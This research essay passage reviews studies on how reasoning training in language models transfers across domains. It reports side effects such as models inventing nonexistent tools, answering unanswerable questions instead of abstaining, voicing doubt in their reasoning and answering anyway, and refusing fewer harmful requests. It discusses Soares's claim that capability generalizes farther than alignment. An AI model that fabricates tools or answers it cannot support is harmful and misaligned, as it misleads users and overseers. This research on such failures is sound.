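A single accuracy score may not show which skill improved. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested five skills separately: calculating, listing all cases, simulating a process step by step, retrieving facts such as theorems, and finding errors. They used the 14B models that Huan and colleagues released, and also trained smaller models themselves by the same recipe.

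After reinforcement learning, the five skills stayed fairly even, but fine-tuning sharply raised some and lowered others. The fine-tuned 14B model scored below its starting level in calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval, while the fine-tuned 4B model roughly tripled its score at finding errors. That gain may partly reflect style, since the test requires an explicit self-check such as "wait, let's recheck", and the training solutions contained many of them. Neither method transferred much to tasks that need little reasoning.

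Bai and colleagues measured almost equal changes in the weights under both methods, and conclude that the training objective matters more than how far the weights move. The similarity is surprising because the learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times higher, and because Yao and colleagues had found that the weights of different reasoning models moved by very different amounts.

The subject of the training problems matters too. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 5,000 problems at a time from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Scores logged during training show how lopsided the transfer was:

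| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on logic. The researchers suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out that knowledge. Training on mathematics may have improved science less than the table suggests. The model's GPQA score rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may only have learned to finish with a usable answer more often.

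They also trained on one subject after another. Science training alone brought the model to 38.3% on GPQA, and mathematics training afterwards cut that to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. This drop nearly meets the strict definition of negative transfer, because the algorithm stayed the same and only the mathematics data was added. When mathematics came first, the model reached 40.8%.

Mixing the subjects prevented the damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4%, 40.0% and 95.4% on the three tests. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8%. The logic score was 31.6 points lower even though logic came last.

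## What the cases have in common, and what they say about a general reasoning ability

Training on mathematics, science and logic together avoided the losses that Yang, Wang and colleagues saw when they trained on one subject after another. Many of the other losses also have at least a partial remedy. The table groups the main cases by the kind of comparison each is based on.

| Kind of comparison | Model and study | What got worse | Change | What restored it |
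|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two products | o1 and o3 (OpenAI) | Wrong answers on PersonQA | 16% → 33% | Not tested |
| Before and after training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, chat (Shi and colleagues) | Declining unanswerable problems | 30% → 8% | Unsolvable problems in the training: 85% |
| Before and after training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained (Fu and colleagues) | Keeping every rule | 16.0% → 10.5% | Small reward for marking off the reasoning: 14.5% |
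| Before and after training on mathematics | DeepMath-Zero (Yao and colleagues) | TriviaQA accuracy | 54.5% → 34.4% | Not tested |
| Before and after training on mathematics | Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues) | IFEval score | 66.2% → 59.6% | Nothing; adding programming gave 56.7% |
| Mathematics after science | Qwen3-4B (Yang, Wang and colleagues) | GPQA accuracy | 38.3% → 25.4% | Mixing the subjects: 40.0% |
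| Before and after training on tool use | Qwen2.5-7B, chat (Yin and colleagues) | Inventing tools when none exist | 34.8% → 90.2% | Preference training: 55.8% |
| Chat models and reasoning models built from them | Two models (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Abstaining on unanswerable questions | 24% less | A system prompt, in part |
| Thinking off and on | Five Qwen3 models (Senthil Kumar) | Keeping precision rules | Down 8.5 points | Activations from thinking off: 52% of failures tested |
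| Less and more thinking | gpt-oss-20b (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Up 25 points | Less thinking |
| Less and more thinking | Claude Opus 4 (Gema and colleagues) | Counting two objects | Nearly 100% → 85–90% | Less thinking |
| Thinking on after a right answer | Distilled 1.5B model (Zhou, Rong and Lin) | Keeping the right answer | Lost in 3.6% of continuations | No practical stopping rule |

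The table lists only losses, so it can't show how common they are. It leaves out gains such as GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, which doubled when thinking was switched on. Some rows are also stronger evidence than others. The gap between o1 and o3 could come from any difference between the two products, while Shi and colleagues tested one model before and after one kind of training.

### An audit of 58 studies

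Yu and colleagues searched the literature up to 30 August 2026 for a study showing that better reasoning makes a model less factually reliable. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. A study shows the trade-off if

Δ*R* > δ_R and Δ*F* < −δ_F

Here δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and the researchers must choose them before the experiment. Every point in a joint confidence region for the two changes must also satisfy both conditions.

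The comparison must isolate one specified change. A study of training has to start both versions from the same base model and hold all other training choices fixed. A study of thinking has to keep the weights and other settings the same. Both need matching questions and graders, and a direct measure of reasoning ability, because a longer chain of thought or the label "reasoning model" doesn't show that a model reasons better.

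Yu and colleagues applied this test to 58 sources, 34 from their own collection of 312 and 24 from further searches. None passed, even without the requirements for preset margins and reported uncertainty. The sources failed for different reasons. The models in each of Yao and colleagues' pairs differed in data, rewards and optimiser. Gekhman and colleagues sorted chains of thought by whether they contained a false fact but did not insert false facts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models' tendency to answer changed along with the length of their thinking. Li and Ng trained reasoning and factuality at the same time.

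Yu and colleagues warn that failing to find harm in a test does not show that no harm occurs. A study can miss a real effect because of its design.

In the study of mathematics training and missing tools, Yin and colleagues trained one model on school mathematics, measured its progress there, and tracked how often it invented tools, so the study might come close to passing. The survey cites it as evidence of "action failures". The main text explains the shortcomings of eight comparisons, but this study is not among them. The survey puts its source-by-source records in a supplement.

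The most likely obstacle for Yin and colleagues' study is its outcome measure. A model that calls a missing tool has failed to decline a request, and the survey separates decisions about whether to act from factual reliability. The lack of error bars can't be the only obstacle if the study was among the 58, because none of those passed even when error bars weren't required. Shi and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because its main outcome is how often a model declines. The audit's negative result therefore provides little evidence about whether mathematics training makes models less willing to decline, which is the harm with the strongest evidence.

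Cheng and colleagues' experiment appeared in October, after the audit's cut-off. In its main evaluation, training on mathematics raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 75.5% to 87.4% (Δ*R* = 11.9) and lowered its HaluEval score from 35.8% to 29.1% (Δ*F* = −6.7). With both margins set at two points, Qwen's changes satisfy the inequality, but Gemma's changes of 2.0 and −1.0 do not.

Even the Qwen result does not count as a pass. Cheng and colleagues set no margins in advance and give no confidence intervals for these scores, and unusable outputs probably affect the HaluEval score. The result also did not replicate. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model on the same collection of problems, its HaluEval score rose by five points.

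### Why the scores fell

A change in how readily models answer explains more of the losses than anything else. Zhao and colleagues found this change when they made models think for longer, and Shi and colleagues found it when they trained models on mathematics. The figures for o1 and o3 are also consistent with it. Yu and colleagues judge that several compatible findings support the hypothesis that rewards favour answering, but they still want a decisive experiment. That would mean training copies of one model with different rewards, keeping the data, budget and evaluation the same, and repeating each run with several random seeds. Gao and colleagues came fairly close when they compared rewards for "I don't know", but they used factual questions, so their results can't show that a habit of guessing spreads from mathematics.

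Other errors come from a poor choice of when or how to reason. The best evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who made a model do better or worse by changing only the first word of its response.

It is less clear how often models lose track of instructions over a long chain of thought. Repeating the rules at the end helped Qwen3-32B. But the length of the reasoning hardly mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments, and Senthil Kumar's results suggest that some failures begin before the model writes any reasoning.

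Other errors occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which is a limit on what reasoning can do and not a side effect of training. Missing knowledge leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway, so these errors also depend on how readily the model answers.

### What a cheap recovery shows

If a small intervention restores a lost skill, the model probably still had the skill and wasn't using it. This inference is safest when the weights stay the same, as they did when a reminder improved Qwen3-32B's compliance.

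Recovery through retraining is weaker evidence that a model still had a skill, because the model may be learning it anew. When Shi and colleagues included unsolvable problems in the training, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had never been fine-tuned as an assistant, learned to decline almost as often as the chat version. Declining is easy to learn from these examples, whether or not a model could do it before.

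Repeated sampling is another way to look for an unused ability. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question on six tests. After mathematics training, Gemma's single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests fell from 23.3% to 21.2%, but over 1,024 attempts it still solved almost as many of the 377 problems (207, compared with 210 before). On the planning task BoxNet, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%.

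Qwen's results on GPQA showed the opposite pattern. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 46.0%, but the trained model never found the right answer to five of the 198 questions in 1,024 attempts, while the original model answered every question correctly at least once. Random guessing would almost certainly match the original model's result, since each question has four options. The trained model's five failures therefore reflect a loss of variety in its answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

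Both models' scores fell on instruction following, refusals and spotting false answers, but none of the six tests measures any of these. These losses matter most here, and nobody has checked whether the models can still produce the better responses.

### One ability or many habits

The results rule out the simplest version of the general-engine reading, that reasoning training improves every task alike. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the same training run improved Qwen's planning but weakened its instruction following. But neither Soares nor Wentworth claims that the gains must transfer evenly. A general problem solver would still need facts about each subject, and some tasks require little reasoning.

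A more careful version puts a selector in front of the general ability. The selector is whatever in the network determines which method the model uses on a given question. Cheng and colleagues' theory separates these two parts. For the strategies *z* that can solve a problem,

*P*(success) = Σ *P*(model picks *z*) × *P*(*z* succeeds)

In an invented example, a model tries to recall the answer to 90% of trivia questions and to derive it for the other 10%. Recall succeeds 60% of the time and derivation never does, so the model scores 54%. Training then raises the success rate of recall to 66%, but the model now uses recall on only 60% of questions and tries to derive the rest. Its score falls to about 40%, even though it has become better at recalling facts.

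This version and the heuristics reading both fit every loss in the table, so deciding between them requires findings that one explains better than the other.

Practice at programming seems to have helped a model with mathematics and planning, which suggests a shared reasoning ability. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, it scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Its score on ACPBench, which tests planning, was 72.1% instead of 66.1%. The AIME comparison needs caution, because differences between training runs can be larger than this gain. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with mathematics alone.

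*ROSS* (2026) reports similar transfer, on a smaller scale, in a newer model. A version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was trained further on its own answers to mathematics problems, and it improved on all the reported tests outside mathematics, which covered programming, instruction following and tool use. Its score on tasks that require using tools over several turns rose from 44.12% to 45.62%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

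Other findings look more like habits than a general reasoning ability. R1 followed instructions about the language of its reasoning, which its developers had rewarded, but largely ignored instructions about its form, which they hadn't. The puzzles that misled models in Gema and colleagues' experiments resembled famous problems, and o3 did better when extra text made the resemblance harder to see. It isn't obvious why clutter would help a general problem solver.

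The way a model practises mathematics can also determine what carries over. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training on mathematics with access to reference material. Models trained with fixed retrieval scored below the original model on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information. A model trained with the paper's "self-learning" protocol, which is meant to teach it to find and apply knowledge, gained 1.7 points, reaching 51.9%. It also gained 2.3 points on CL-bench, which tests learning from complex material. All of these models practised mathematics, so a general ability gained from mathematics should have helped them all, but the small gain came from the model that had practised something similar to the test.

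Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps and used them to predict its scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. If one ability were growing steadily, we would expect the scores to rise more evenly, although training noise could hide this.

The findings fit the idea that a reasoning model has a few procedures that can help in many subjects, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts, but fairly narrow triggers for using them. Whether the model uses these procedures, and whether it stops in time, depends heavily on how closely the question resembles its training. This is closer to a set of heuristics than to a single general reasoning ability, although the procedures may be too broad to call habits.

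The selector version can be refuted only if its defenders say in advance what the selector is responsible for. Otherwise they can attribute any failure to it. One test would hold the strategy fixed and compare how often it succeeds before and after training, a comparison Cheng and colleagues did not report. If mathematics training made a model worse at carrying out a strategy, a bad selector could not explain that loss. A stronger test would make the same comparison for recall and instruction following, and make the model use a suitable strategy on tasks unlike those it was trained on. If the selector version is right, most of the losses would then disappear.

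Existing results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' first-word experiments support the selector version. But on the hard tests in Guan and colleagues' data, even a perfect choice between thinking and not thinking would barely raise average accuracy. Few errors on those tests come from choosing the wrong mode, although the model might still be choosing the wrong strategy within a mode.

The dispute matters little in practice if developers have to train a new selector for every kind of task, because a general ability would then give them little that a collection of habits wouldn't. The general-engine reading makes a practical difference only if something simple, such as a prompt, can direct the ability at new goals. The reminder experiments show this on a small scale for rules the models could already follow, but not for unfamiliar goals.

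### Broad models and Gary Marcus's objection

The leading models of late 2026 are good at far more than mathematics. Some answer most hard factual questions correctly, and some follow more than 80% of the unfamiliar rules in IFBench. These results don't necessarily mean that training on hard problems has produced a general reasoning ability.

However, their developers trained them on many kinds of task. Such training can produce broad skill whether or not the tasks draw on a shared ability, so the range of these models' skills doesn't show that any of them spread from mathematics. NVIDIA used several specialised teachers for its Nemotron model, which suggests that the company didn't expect training in one subject to produce skill in the others, though it may simply have found several teachers more efficient.

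Wentworth's argument predicts general components only when training is varied, so the narrow experiments on small models don't test it well. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, mixing three subjects did little more for the model's GPQA score than training on science alone. To check for a general ability in a large model, researchers would need to leave a whole kind of task out of its training and then test the model on it. Developers rarely disclose enough about their data for outsiders to try this.

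In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to inferring general ability from success in mathematics. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. People who excel at mathematics may struggle with writing or understanding others, so a system that solves some hard mathematics problems isn't necessarily good at everything.

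That point shows the inference isn't guaranteed, but success in one field could still be some evidence about another. Marcus's second argument is stronger because it explains where the progress occurs. In mathematics, software can check answers and generate almost unlimited practice problems with known solutions. The same is true of much programming, but nobody can check a military strategy that way. His argument matches how RLVR works and predicts the uneven transfer in the experiments. But developers have since extended automatic checks to factual claims, formatting rules and decisions to decline, and models improved at all three.

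Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who thought it "quite safe" to say that no AI system could put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher did this in 11 days. Davis was wrong about the pace of progress, but Marcus's argument predicts success on this kind of task, because a computer can check every step of the proof.

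Marcus's doubt that Astra would stop hallucinating has held up better. On the October version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra gave a false answer to about half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share was only 4%. Strong mathematical ability therefore neither prevents false answers nor makes them unavoidable.

### Whether competence spreads without restraint

Some of these losses suggest a more worrying interpretation. Rewarding correct answers makes a model more skilful, including at other tasks, but gives it no reason to decline a request it can't fulfil or to obey a rule that doesn't affect the result. If training spreads skill across tasks while making models less likely to abstain or follow instructions, that would be a small version of Soares's claim that capabilities generalise farther than alignment.

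The clearest example is the model that Yin and colleagues trained on tool use. Its score rose from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate test with tools and situations it had not seen in training, but it became much worse at recognising when it had no tool to use. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt in their chains of thought and then answer anyway, so these models seem able to notice a problem but fail to act on it.

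The same model scored only slightly lower on instruction following. Its IFEval score fell from 62.4% to 59.8%, which could be due to chance, and its ComplexBench score fell from 60.8% to 59.4%. Abstention and instruction following therefore don't have to decline together, and "restraint" may be a misleading name for two separate things.

The skill in this example also didn't spread very far, since the model trained on tool use and improved at tool use. The argument would be stronger if training on mathematics alone had made a model better with real tools and more likely to invent missing ones. Yin and colleagues found more invented tools after mathematics training, but they don't report whether that model also got better at using real ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Gemma got better at tool requests after mathematics training and refused slightly fewer harmful requests, which faintly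 resembles that pattern. Qwen got worse at both tool requests and refusing harmful requests.

One reply is that many of the effects are small. For example, mathematics training barely changed how often Gemma and the model in *CFA* refused harmful requests. This reply holds for much of the evidence on obedience and refusals, but not for abstention, where Shi and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both found large changes.

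Another reply is that the losses are reversible. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, adding unsolvable problems raised refusals above their original level, with some loss in mathematics. Some recovery happens even without a reward for restraint. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, it regained about half of what it had lost on the two refusal tests after training on mathematics alone. If gaining competence reduced restraint, we would expect more training for competence to make the loss worse. But in Yin and colleagues' model, preference training undid only part of the damage and removed nearly half of the gain in tool use.

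The most important reply is that models learn restraint when developers reward it, just as they learn competence, and that restraint too can extend beyond the training examples. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) tested this by having models judge whether they had enough evidence to answer. When the prompt invited refusal, a model rewarded for staying within its evidence refused correctly in all 40 cases. Models given only instructions did so in 75–85% of cases, depending on the rating session, and models trained on examples of reasoning did so in 60–75%. The paper treats this comparison as weak because the models given only instructions already did well. Still, the result is consistent with Shi and colleagues' results and with Pyatkin and colleagues' success in teaching a model to follow unfamiliar rules.

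On this account, the asymmetry comes from what developers chose to reward, not from the nature of competence. That is reassuring about current models, whose developers can write tests for missing tools or unsolvable problems, but less so about forms of restraint that nobody thinks to test. A single reward for correct answers improves many skills at once, while developers may have to notice each missing restraint, build a check for it and accept some loss of performance. Soares asks whether they can keep doing so for much more capable systems, which can't be determined from experiments on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.
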